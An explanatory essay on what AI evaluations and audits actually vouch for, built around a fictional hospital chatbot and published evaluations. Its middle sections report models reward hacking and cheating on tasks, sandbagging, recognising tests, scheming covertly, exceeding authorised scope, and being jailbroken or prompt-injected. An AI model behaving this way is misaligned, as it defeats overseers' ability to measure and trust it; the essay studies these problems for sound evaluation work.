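# Stating what an AI evaluation or audit vouches for, and what it takes on trust

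## What does it mean for an evaluation or audit to vouch for something?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. An AI audit is a wider examination, in which a qualified party checks a company's systems, records and statements against evidence. Customers, insurers, regulators and patients rely on the results because few of them could examine such a system themselves. Each evaluator checks certain properties of a certain system under certain conditions, accepts some further facts from other people, and leaves the rest unexamined.

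Most readers never see those boundaries. They see a phrase, often something like "independently evaluated for safety", in which nearly every word could mean several things. "Independently" might mean that a government institute ran tests at its own expense, or that the developer hired a consultant and chose what the consultant would look at. "Evaluated" might mean two weeks of attempts to make the system misbehave, or an afternoon with one benchmark (a fixed set of scored questions). It also leaves out the result, since a system that fails every test has still been evaluated. "Safety" is the broadest of the three. A biosecurity specialist will take it to mean that the system won't help anyone make a pathogen, while a doctor will take it to mean that the system won't give advice that could hurt a patient.

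The field's terms do little to clarify what an assessment vouches for. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk that draws on a review of hundreds of assessment efforts, Bogen (2025) observes that people use "red teaming", "auditing", "evaluation" and "impact assessment" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different activities. Bogen warns that assessments can become a checkbox exercise that gives false confidence. One of the talk's examples is a New York City law that requires independent audits of automated hiring tools. Those audits measure a specific bias metric, so they are good for comparing organisations but poor at finding new forms of discrimination. An employer can truthfully call such a tool independently audited, but a job applicant will reasonably assume the audit covered more than that metric.

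### Words for the checking

Official definitions are still unsettled. In July 2025 NIST, the US standards institute, outlined a standard on AI testing that would begin by defining key terms and distinguishing evaluation from testing. A year later, alongside its draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST was still asking the public how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

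Two recent glossaries define "evaluation" differently. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses it for a particular test or measurement, and uses "assessment" for the broader judgement, which may also draw on documents and interviews, about whether evidence supports a claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Reading a company's board minutes to judge its safety practices is therefore an evaluation by this definition, but part of an assessment by OpenAI's. The narrower definition is better here because readers who see the word "evaluation" then know that somebody measured something.

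Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. It does not have to involve running the model, and an evaluator can run a model for weeks without verifying any of the developer's claims.

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. They reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for third-party work with deep, secure access to non-public information. They say most outside evaluators today have only black-box access, meaning they can query a model and read its outputs but can't inspect its internals. Much of what people ordinarily call auditing would therefore not meet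 their definition.

Certification is the most formal of these terms. Two pages from Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure project, reproduce the international definitions. Gaia-X's *Certification* defines it as a third-party attestation about the thing being assessed. An attestation is a statement, based on a decision, that the thing meets specified requirements. So certification depends on a written list of requirements. An evaluator who reports only that a model answered 12% of some questions has not certified the model, because the report doesn't state that it meets any requirements. According to a note in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, the assurance an attestation gives does not in itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees.

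"Third-party" has a definition too. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the international standards bodies publish for testing and certification, the question is who performs the activity and what interest they have in its object:

- A first-party activity is the work of whoever provides the object. It stays first-party if an outside consultant does the work on the provider's behalf and under the provider's control.
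- A second-party activity is the work of someone with a user's interest, such as a purchaser. Regulators who protect the public count here as well.
- A third-party activity is the work of someone independent of the provider and with no user interest.

These categories are based on interest and control, and they leave out some things a reader would want to know. Bogen treats independence as a scale, with external teams that work under contract, and face limits on what they can publish and when, in the middle. The most independent investigators have no contract with the company but often lack the access to check technical details, so more independence doesn't necessarily mean better evidence.

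### Words for the thing checked

A model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers called weights. A system is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters and surrounding software, and it is what people use. The harness is the part of that software through which the model carries out a task. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during and after training, so one model name can cover many checkpoints. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to copy, which lets anyone with the equipment fine-tune it.

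A system card is a developer's description of a model or product, its risks and its tests. "Model card" is the older name, and developers use the two terms loosely. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A system card can include many test results without making that argument.

### A hospital, a clinic company and a laboratory

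The following case is fictional. In March 2026 a laboratory releases Alder, an open-weight language model, with a model card. The month before, an outside evaluator had tested Alder for help with dangerous biology by asking a checkpoint supplied by the laboratory 400 questions about making and handling pathogens. The checkpoint refused or wrongly answered all but a few. In June a software company fine-tunes Alder on clinic conversations and sells the result as Alder-Clinic. In September a hospital connects Alder-Clinic to its booking system and deploys it as a patient assistant that answers questions about symptoms, medicines and appointments.

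The laboratory is upstream of the company, which is upstream of the hospital. Alder-Clinic is a derivative model, one that someone made by altering another model.

When an evaluator vouches for something, the claim has seven parts, and a reader who lacks any of them has to guess exactly what the claim covers.

| Part | What the reader needs to know | The evaluator's claim about Alder |
|---|---|---|
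| Property | Which capability, behaviour or safeguard | Help with making and handling pathogens |
| System | Which version, with which tools and safeguards | One checkpoint from February, without tools |
| Conditions | Who asked for what, and with how much effort | Plain written questions, one attempt each |
| Date | When the work took place | Two weeks in February 2026 |
| Method | What the evaluator did to reach the result | Biologists graded each answer |
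| Confidence | How sure the evaluator is, given that work | High for plain questions, low for a determined expert |
| Reliance | Who may act on the claim, and for what | The laboratory, in deciding whether to release Alder |

A name alone doesn't identify the system that was tested. OpenAI uses "configuration" for the exact tested system and evaluation conditions, and recommends that evaluators report the model's reasoning setting, tool access, harness and safeguards. In the Alder case, "without tools" matters a good deal because the hospital's version has a tool.

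Test conditions are easy to overlook because they can seem incidental. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. An evaluator who tests from a recognisable account may therefore get slightly more cautious answers than the public will.

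An evaluation's claim should include a date because companies keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings and the conditions under which those findings hold. Confidence in a finding depends on how much work the evaluator did and how much access they had. Professional auditors express this confidence through formal levels of assurance.

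Reliance is the part that reports most easily leave unstated. The evaluator designed the Alder test to inform a release decision, and a hospital's purchasing committee would need something else. Financial auditors have long known a version of this problem, which they call the expectations gap. The public believes that an audit guarantees, for example, the absence of fraud, but the auditor's mandate is more limited.

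### Four bases for a claim

Within a single report, the evaluator knows different things in different ways. The basis of a claim is how the party making it knows it, and there are four possibilities:

- **Tested.** The evaluator put the 400 questions to Alder and graded the answers.
- **Reviewed from documents.** The evaluator read the laboratory's description of how it removed pathogen research from the training data, but did not inspect the data.
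- **Taken on another party's word.** The laboratory told the evaluator that the February checkpoint was the one it would release.
- **Not examined.** Nobody asked Alder for medical advice.

A claim that rests on another party's word may still be true, and a good document can be better evidence than a sloppy test. The basis matters because it shows who has to be right for the claim to hold. If the laboratory was wrong about the checkpoint, the evaluator's careful grading describes a model that nobody released. "Not examined" is the hardest category to fill in, because the list of things nobody looked at is endless. The useful entries are the ones a reader would otherwise assume someone had covered.

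The pre-deployment summary for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 shows these bases used together. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, made a preliminary assessment of the model's ability to do AI research and development. Its primary evidence was information from Anthropic (scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with a staff member), together with background knowledge about trends and earlier models. METR supplemented this with a small number of its own evaluations during ten business days of access. A reader who knew only that METR had evaluated the model would probably assume that METR's own evaluations were the main evidence. METR disclosed that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the text.

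The 212 scores also show that the basis for a claim depends on who makes it, as well as on the fact claimed. Anthropic may have the scores as test results, while METR had them as information from Anthropic. A claim's basis can weaken in this way each time someone new repeats it, even if the wording stays the same.

### How the phrase outruns the evidence

The wording also changes in the hospital case. The laboratory describes the biology test on an inner page of Alder's card and writes "independently evaluated for safety" in the summary at the top, which is generous but defensible. After reading the summary, the software company advertises Alder-Clinic as "built on a model independently evaluated for safety". This is still true, but the evaluation was of Alder, not the product being sold. The hospital then tells patients in a leaflet that its new assistant "has been independently evaluated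 for safety".

Nobody in this chain set out to deceive, but no evidence supports the hospital's sentence. The questions, the graded answers and the evaluator's notes all concern a February checkpoint of Alder. The evaluator never saw the fine-tuned weights, the hospital's instructions to the model or the link to the booking system. The meaning of "safety" has also changed. A patient with chest pain who reads the leaflet wants to know whether the assistant will send them to the emergency department, and no one has tested that. The hospital's sentence is an inherited claim, one that a party repeats or relies on without having checked it.

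Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the frontier model or system beneath its product has also been audited. This supports the leaflet less than it seems to, because it makes the upstream audit necessary, while the hospital has treated it as sufficient. They also call for separate assessments at the point of deployment, particularly in high-risk settings. Their proposal would not cover the hospital, because it concentrates on closed-weight models and leaves out companies that only deploy what others have built.

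A scope statement is the part of a report that sets out what the evaluator checked, on which system, how and when, and what they left out. It gives each party in the chain something more exact to pass on.

This question has become more pressing in late 2026 because laboratories have promised outsiders much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company has begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces a narrower programme with four organisations. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for how embedded evaluators should report what they find.

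The public is already reading the results of evaluations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Two weeks later, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) summarized the assessment in one sentence, which covered Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development and the concern this had caused but did not mention the redactions.

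## What claim can a test result support?

Suppose Alder refused or wrongly answered 394 of the evaluator's 400 pathogen questions. The laboratory might take that as evidence that Alder can't help with pathogen work, that its safeguards hold, that it is safer than a rival model, or that it tends to refuse such requests. The result doesn't support these claims equally well. Refusals are evidence about the safeguards, while wrong answers are evidence about capability. If 300 of the 394 were refusals, the evaluator has learned little about Alder's capability.

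OpenAI's May 2026 guidance covers capability, safeguards and comparison, and recommends a different test set-up for each. In a footnote, OpenAI leaves open how to evaluate a model's tendencies (propensities). This is difficult partly because a harness that lets a model work for longer may also change how the model misbehaves.

| Claim | Set-up it needs | What the evaluator should report |
|---|---|---|
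| The system can do X | The strongest harness, tools and budget a capable user would reasonably have | Harness, budget, elicitation methods, and why the set-up is a fair stand-in |
| The safeguards hold against X | The strongest credible attack by a stated kind of adversary | Safeguard configuration, attack strategy, attacker's budget |
| System A does better than system B | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both | The shared set-up and its known limits |
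| The system tends to do X | OpenAI leaves this open | OpenAI leaves this open |

### What a system can do

Completing a task even once without cheating shows that a system can do it. Failure is harder to interpret, because the system may lack the ability or may have had a poor prompt, a missing tool or too little time. Elicitation is the evaluator's effort to rule out those other explanations. Nobody can be certain of having ruled them all out, so a capability score is usually a lower bound on what the system can do.

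Too small a budget is the easiest of these explanations to check. Evaluators set the budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a starker case. AISI estimates that one of its ranges would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested could finish that range with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have correctly reported that no model finished, and many readers would have concluded that no model could.

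Estimates of a model's time horizon also depend on the token budget. To produce one, evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks, then find the task length at which a model has a given predicted chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. When AISI raised the budget on its narrower cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the 80% horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. AISI says elsewhere that the longest task in that suite takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate extrapolates beyond the tasks the models attempted.

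A larger token budget doesn't always raise scores much. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared typical published budgets with much larger ones. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, although they used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, which uses physician-designed rubrics to score answers in medical conversations, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. They don't treat the HealthBench score as a ceiling, because a different harness might produce a higher one.

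The HealthBench results also show that a capability score can be far from what a user gets. In the main experiment, a model could submit many answers, and McFadyen and colleagues counted the best one. When they scored only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, results fell on most benchmarks, and furthest on HealthBench, because models reached a good answer and then moved away from it. A patient who asks Alder-Clinic about a medicine has no rubric for picking the best of several answers. So for the hospital, a best-answer score would be evidence of what the model can produce, but only weak evidence of what patients will read.

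OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of a success where evaluators can measure repeated attempts. If a model succeeds once in twenty attempts and each attempt costs $20, a success costs about $400. Many attackers could afford that, so the low success rate alone can make the model look weaker than it is.

All of this assumes that the successes are real. Reward hacking, in which a model earns credit through a shortcut in the task or the scoring, raises scores. OpenAI gives the example of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, which first produced a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and excluding them lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Contamination, where a model has seen the answers in training or can look them up during the test, also raises scores. Refusals and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance)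 lower them. An evaluator who hasn't looked for these problems can't be sure whether the score is too high or too low.

The later model GPT-5.6 Sol gave evaluators more trouble. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated on the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

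- With cheating attempts marked as failures, its usual method, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40.
- With those attempts discarded, it was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.
- With those attempts counted as successes, it was more than 270 hours.

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable if the claim is that the model can do the task as set, but it probably underestimates that ability, since a model that cheated might also have managed the task honestly. Counting cheating as success instead measures the ability to pass by any means, which a security team might well care about. METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

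### What the name of a test promises

A test can measure the wrong thing even with a generous budget and no cheating. Construct validity is how well a test measures what its makers claim it measures. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's contribution to a series by the AAIMES Network of public AI institutes, distinguishes construct validity from external validity, which is how closely the test reflects the conditions of use the evaluator wants to know about.

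The name "time horizon" suggests more than the measurement shows. An eight-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a human expert eight hours. It doesn't mean that the system can work alone for a day or do a day of somebody's job, and METR rejects both readings in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its own review of the measure, which it updated several times in 2026. AI agents are typically several times faster than the human expert on the tasks they complete. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and results that no algorithm can score. The human used for comparison is also new to the project, like a freelancer, and would be slower than an experienced member of staff.

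Even within software, a horizon doesn't guarantee that a model will succeed at any particular task. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A vendor who cited an eight-hour horizon as evidence that a model could run a clinic's front desk for a day would be using the figure in a way METR never intended.

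What counts as a pass matters as much as the test's name. In its guidance *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks researchers who study how AI affects users to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail, and to measure both harm and excessive refusal. Measuring both matters for the hospital too, because if its only test is whether Alder-Clinic sends patients with chest pain to the emergency department, an assistant that sends every patient there will get full marks.

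### How well safeguards hold

Attackers choose their inputs, so a claim about safeguards has to specify the attacker. The biologists' 400 plain questions are a fair test of Alder's safeguards against someone who types a request and gives up when refused, but a poor test of them against a specialist who has a week and software to automate the attempts.

AISI's experts tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a custom harness that kept a successful trick working across many turns and applied it to one malicious cyber request after another. According to OpenAI's system card, it took them six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

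Other outside testers also attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked every high-severity jailbreak it had verified from those campaigns. This result supports a claim about attacks OpenAI already knew of. It is weaker evidence about whether experts could find new ones with six more hours of effort, particularly since AISI reports finding vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

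The claim a test result supports also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an average per-query rate of 99.79% for resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with 300 attempts would get through at least once about 47% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since some attacks work repeatedly and attackers learn from failures, but the calculation shows why an average should be reported alongside the number of attempts an attacker can make. OpenAI does this for multi-turn jailbreaks, counting the model as successful over n attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all n.

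OpenAI also warns that an evaluator who gives the attacker far more resources than any real adversary would have may overstate how likely or severe a failure is.

### How systems compare

Comparing two systems requires the same tasks, scoring and budget for both. This can conflict with strong elicitation, because a shared harness may suit one system better than the other. OpenAI accepts a standard harness for comparison, as long as the score isn't presented as the most a system can do. The budget can also change the measured gap between systems. AISI found that newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a test with a small budget may understate a new model's improvement. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range.

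Chance can also produce a gap between two models' scores. The AAIMES Network gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate on relevantly similar questions runs from 74% to 89%. If another model scores 87, the intervals overlap, and there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better.

Overlapping intervals are only a rough guide when both models answer the same questions. An exact McNemar test makes better use of the data. It ignores the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, and checks whether the remaining disagreements favour one model more than chance would. For scores of 83 and 87, the most favourable case for the higher scorer is that it got right every question the other did, plus four more. A split at least that lopsided would occur 12.5% of the time by chance, above the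 usual 5% limit, so a lead of four questions cannot be significant on this test.

OpenAI used this test in its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model in the same family. The model's safety score for sexual content was 0.806, down from 0.857 for the previous production model, and OpenAI marked the fall as statistically significant. The score for hate fell further, from 0.904 to 0.827, but OpenAI did not mark that fall as significant, so chance is a more plausible explanation for it than for the smaller fall.

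### What finding nothing shows

Safety reports often include tests with zero failures. The software company, for example, might give Alder-Clinic 300 descriptions of medical emergencies and find that it recommends urgent care every time. This result wouldn't justify reporting that the assistant doesn't miss emergencies.

Suppose the true failure rate is p. The chance that one trial passes is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

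(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than a few dozen trials, this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is 9.5% after 30 clean trials, just under 1% after 300, and about 0.1% after 3,000. If the hospital has 100,000 similar conversations, 300 clean trials are compatible with up to about 1,000 missed emergencies.

The trials also have to be independent. If the company wrote 30 emergencies and ran each ten times, it has 300 results but perhaps little more information than 30 trials would give. In the worst case, where the ten runs of each emergency always agree, the bound goes back to 9.5%.

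The bound covers only inputs like those in the sample. Suppose the company's staff wrote all 300 descriptions in clear English, but a tenth of the hospital's patients write in another language. Of 100,000 emergency conversations, 90,000 resemble the test, and the bound allows up to about 900 failures among them. The test gives no bound for the other 10,000, so anywhere from none to all of them could fail. Testing another 3,000 descriptions in clear English would not narrow that range.

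Sampling can also make a system look worse than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI builds some of its safety benchmarks from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it notes in the Astra card that the error rates don't represent average production traffic. Testing on such conversations is a sensible way to find faults, but the resulting failure rate, high or low, can't be taken as the rate among ordinary users.

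When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported results from an evaluation it had built to test whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, exceeded the authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in 0%. The improvement is large, but how low a failure rate the result can support depends on the number of cases. Zero failures in 50 cases would give an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate, and zero in 1,000 would give 0.3%. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised the card's alignment section to state that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

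### How a system tends to behave

A claim about a tendency is a claim about how often a model does something in real use, so the test conditions have to resemble real use in every way that affects the behaviour. This is hard because a model may behave differently when it takes the situation to be a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's capability to distinguish testing from deployment and adapt its behaviour accordingly. Apollo, an evaluator that specialises in detecting deception by AI systems, looks for signs of evaluation awareness in the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

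Apollo's evaluation of GPT-5.5, described in OpenAI's system card, included a test for sandbagging. The model had a reason to do badly, because it learned that a high score might lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its deployment. It still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. But in 52% of the samples with that incentive, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it thought the task was an alignment evaluation, compared with 0% of the counterfactual samples, which had no such incentive. This suggests that the incentive itself made the model suspect a test. If so, the flaw is hard to fix, because a sandbagging test has to give the model some reason to underperform.

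Even if every wrong answer came from the 48% of samples in which the model did not mention a test, it would still have answered more than 99% of those questions correctly. So there is no sign that it sandbagged when it did not mention a test. However, a model may recognize a test without writing that it has. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which used the model's internal activity as well as its text and found unstated awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for stated awareness. "GPT-5.5 does not sandbag" is therefore too broad. The evidence supports something closer to "GPT-5.5 did not sandbag on these tests, and in about half the samples of one of them its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an evaluation".

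Evaluation awareness seems to be a growing problem. The news outlet Transformer reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra voiced much more of it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Apollo thought this limited what its tests of Astra could show.

### From an original claim to a restricted one

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, propose a procedure for rewriting claims that may not extend beyond the test. They start from a difference:

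ED = P(test) − P(deployment)

ED is the rate of some behaviour, such as deception, in contexts that look like a test, minus its rate on the same tasks in contexts that resemble ordinary use. In one worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and the developer claims that the rate in deployment is at most 10%. Suppose other evidence puts ED at −20 percentage points. The deployment rate is then 5 − (−20) = 25%, so the developer's claim is false even though the test result was well below the limit. An average score can't reveal this difference, because a model that misbehaves half the time everywhere has the same average, over an equal mix of contexts, as one that always misbehaves in one kind and never in the other.

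Their procedure is called TRACE, for Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation. It has five steps:

1. The auditor quotes the original claim and puts it in measurable form: which behaviour, how to score it, which model version, which deployment, and what threshold if there is one.
2. The auditor builds a set of test-like contexts and a set of deployment-like ones, then has independent raters try to tell them apart. If no defensible deployment-like set is possible, the auditor records the claim as undetermined.
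3. The auditor collects the available evidence that the model distinguishes the two, from its behaviour, its written reasoning and, with enough access, its internal activity.
4. The auditor reruns the tasks in the deployment-like contexts and estimates ED, then removes suspicious cues one at a time to see which of them matter.
5. The auditor publishes the original claim beside a restricted one and gives the reason for the change.

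There are four possible outcomes for a claim. It may hold within stated limits, as "the model can do this" usually does. It may have to be weakened, as will a claim about how often something happens if ED is sizeable. The auditor may have to withdraw it as a claim about deployment, as in the 25% example, or leave it undetermined for lack of evidence.

One case Vishwarupe and colleagues examine is a joint project by OpenAI and Apollo to train models against scheming. As Vishwarupe and colleagues reconstruct it, the original claim is that the trained models scheme in deployment at a rate below some acceptable threshold. Training made covert actions less frequent in tests. But it also increased the models' situational awareness, and covert actions became more frequent again when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being evaluated. The restricted claim is that training reduced covert actions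 under the reported test conditions. Vishwarupe and colleagues add that the reduction came at least partly through awareness, so the result can't by itself establish that it would last in deployment.

Apollo's figures allow a test of that restriction. For OpenAI's o3 model, removing evaluation-aware reasoning raised the rate of covert action from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Covert action was less frequent with the reasoning in both comparisons, although the first difference was nearly twice as large as the second. If deployment resembled the condition without awareness, ED would be 13.2 − 24.2 = −11 points. A claim that covert actions stay below 15% would then hold in the test but fail in deployment, while a claim that they stay below 25% would hold in both. OpenAI and Apollo published no threshold that would determine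 which case applies.

Even the −11 comes from a test in which researchers deleted some of the model's reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a replay under deployment conditions, and the deletion may disturb the model in other ways. Apollo also attributes the figures to o3 without saying whether they come from before or after the anti-scheming training, and the original claim concerns the trained model. To find out how much of the improvement depends on awareness, researchers would need to compare the model before and after that training, with the same reasoning suppressed in both cases.

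Withdrawing the claim about deployment is justified here because an experiment found that the suspected cue changed the measured behaviour by a meaningful amount, and the claim depended on that cue not mattering. General suspicion would not be enough, because no test is quite the same as deployment. An auditor could restrict every behavioural claim on that basis, and the restriction would mean nothing. The experiment doesn't show that the training fails in deployment. Awareness plausibly accounts for part of the improvement, but that stronger claim is less secure.

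The formula is less useful than its prominence suggests, because calculating ED requires an estimate of the deployment rate, and anyone who has that estimate can compare it with the threshold directly. TRACE's contribution is the obligation to say where the estimate came from. Vishwarupe and colleagues identify the choice of deployment-like contexts as the central governance question. A developer who makes that choice alone could pick contexts in which the model does well. In the Alder case, the hospital has a better source than either the laboratory or the software company does, because a supervised pilot would give it real questions from its own patients.

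## Which system was tested, and how long does the result hold?

A pilot at the hospital would test Alder-Clinic as it was at the time. If the software company then rewrote the model's instructions, or the hospital gave the assistant access to patient records, the results would apply to a system that is no longer in use. An evaluator therefore has to identify the tested system precisely enough for someone else to tell whether they have the same one. This usually means naming eight things.

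| What to name | What to record | How a change could reverse a finding about Alder-Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The exact weights file and its numerical precision | A later checkpoint refuses fewer dangerous questions |
| Reasoning setting | How long the model may work before it answers | On a faster setting, the model misses a drug interaction it used to catch |
| System prompt | The full text of the standing instructions | A new instruction to be brief removes the advice to call an ambulance |
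| Harness | Version, memory rules, number of attempts | The harness drops old messages, including one about an allergy |
| Tools | Which tools, with what permissions | A link to patient records lets one patient obtain another's details |
| Filters | Which filters, at what thresholds | A stricter filter blocks urgent questions about overdoses |
| Routing | Which requests go to which model | A smaller model answers at busy times |
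| Date | Days of testing, and versions of any outside data | The assistant's list of medicines predates a recall |

A finding can reverse without any change to the weights if the product routes some conversations to a smaller model. Suppose the full-size model misses 1% of emergencies, the smaller model misses 10%, and the hospital will accept 2%. If 30% of emergency conversations go to the smaller model, the product misses 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%. An evaluator who tested only the full-size model would correctly report that it met the limit, but the product would exceed it. The product reaches the limit when about 11% of emergency conversations go to the smaller model.

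Published scores need the same detail. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, tairc's essay on AI documentation, notes that a bare figure such as "82 percent accuracy" leaves out the dataset version, prompt format, system configuration and date, among other details. The essay also warns that a revision to one layer can invalidate another without anyone noticing. For example, a company might replace the model behind an unchanged interface. The product's description would still look right, but its test results would be for the old model.

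### Accurate findings, wrong conclusions

An evaluator can state exactly which system was tested and still mislead people about the risk, because that system was the wrong thing to examine or only part of what needed examining. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating a partial or simplified object of study as if it were enough to judge the whole. They describe four ways it happens.

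The first is portfolio blindness, in which an auditor examines only the most visible or best-behaved system. A frontier developer has many others, including preview builds for partners, versions fine-tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor could truthfully report that a laboratory's public chatbot refuses questions about pathogens, even though the laboratory's staff use a version that answers them.

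Configuration drift can mislead people even when the checkpoint stays the same. The laboratory might relax a filter's threshold, swap in a different safety classifier or change the routing for some users at some times of day. Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot in February with a strict filter, and in April the laboratory loosens the filter because nurses complain that it blocks ordinary questions. The February result is still correct for the configuration tested, but anyone who cites it in May is describing a product that is no longer deployed. According to Brundage and colleagues, the error is treating one configuration as a stand-in for the deployed system without establishing that the two match and will continue to match.

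A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. Alder-Clinic might correctly tell a patient to see a doctor today, and the booking tool might correctly offer the next free appointment, which is in nine days. Both parts work as designed, but the patient waits nine days for care needed today. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* says that a model that scores well on leaderboards may likewise fail once a company combines it with the company's own data, guardrails and multi-turn workflows. Conversely, strong controls can keep a system's risk low even if the model inside it has worrying capabilities.

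The fourth error concerns security. A company may protect its public service well, with authentication, rate limits and monitoring for abuse, but leave the stored weights exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run them without any of those protections. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have had intellectual property related to AI research stolen. Anyone can do the same with an open-weight model without stealing it, because a filter on the laboratory's own Alder chat service isn't part of the download.

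From these errors, Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the most important unit of analysis. That is persuasive for judging how much risk a laboratory creates, but less so for the hospital, which wants to know about one product and could learn more from a careful test of it than from a company-wide audit. A finding's narrowness is a problem only when someone applies the finding beyond what was tested.

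### Published cases

The best-known mismatch between a tested model and the released one involved Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that Meta released in April 2025. A version of it did well on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer, but testers then found that this was not the version Meta had released. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta had labelled the entry as optimised for conversation, and LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models. When questioned, Meta said that it experiments with many versions.

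In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers in these comparisons. LMArena also added the released version to its rankings, where it placed 32nd, according to a user's post of 11 April quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The experimental version's label on the leaderboard was accurate, but it helped only people who compared it with the name on the download.

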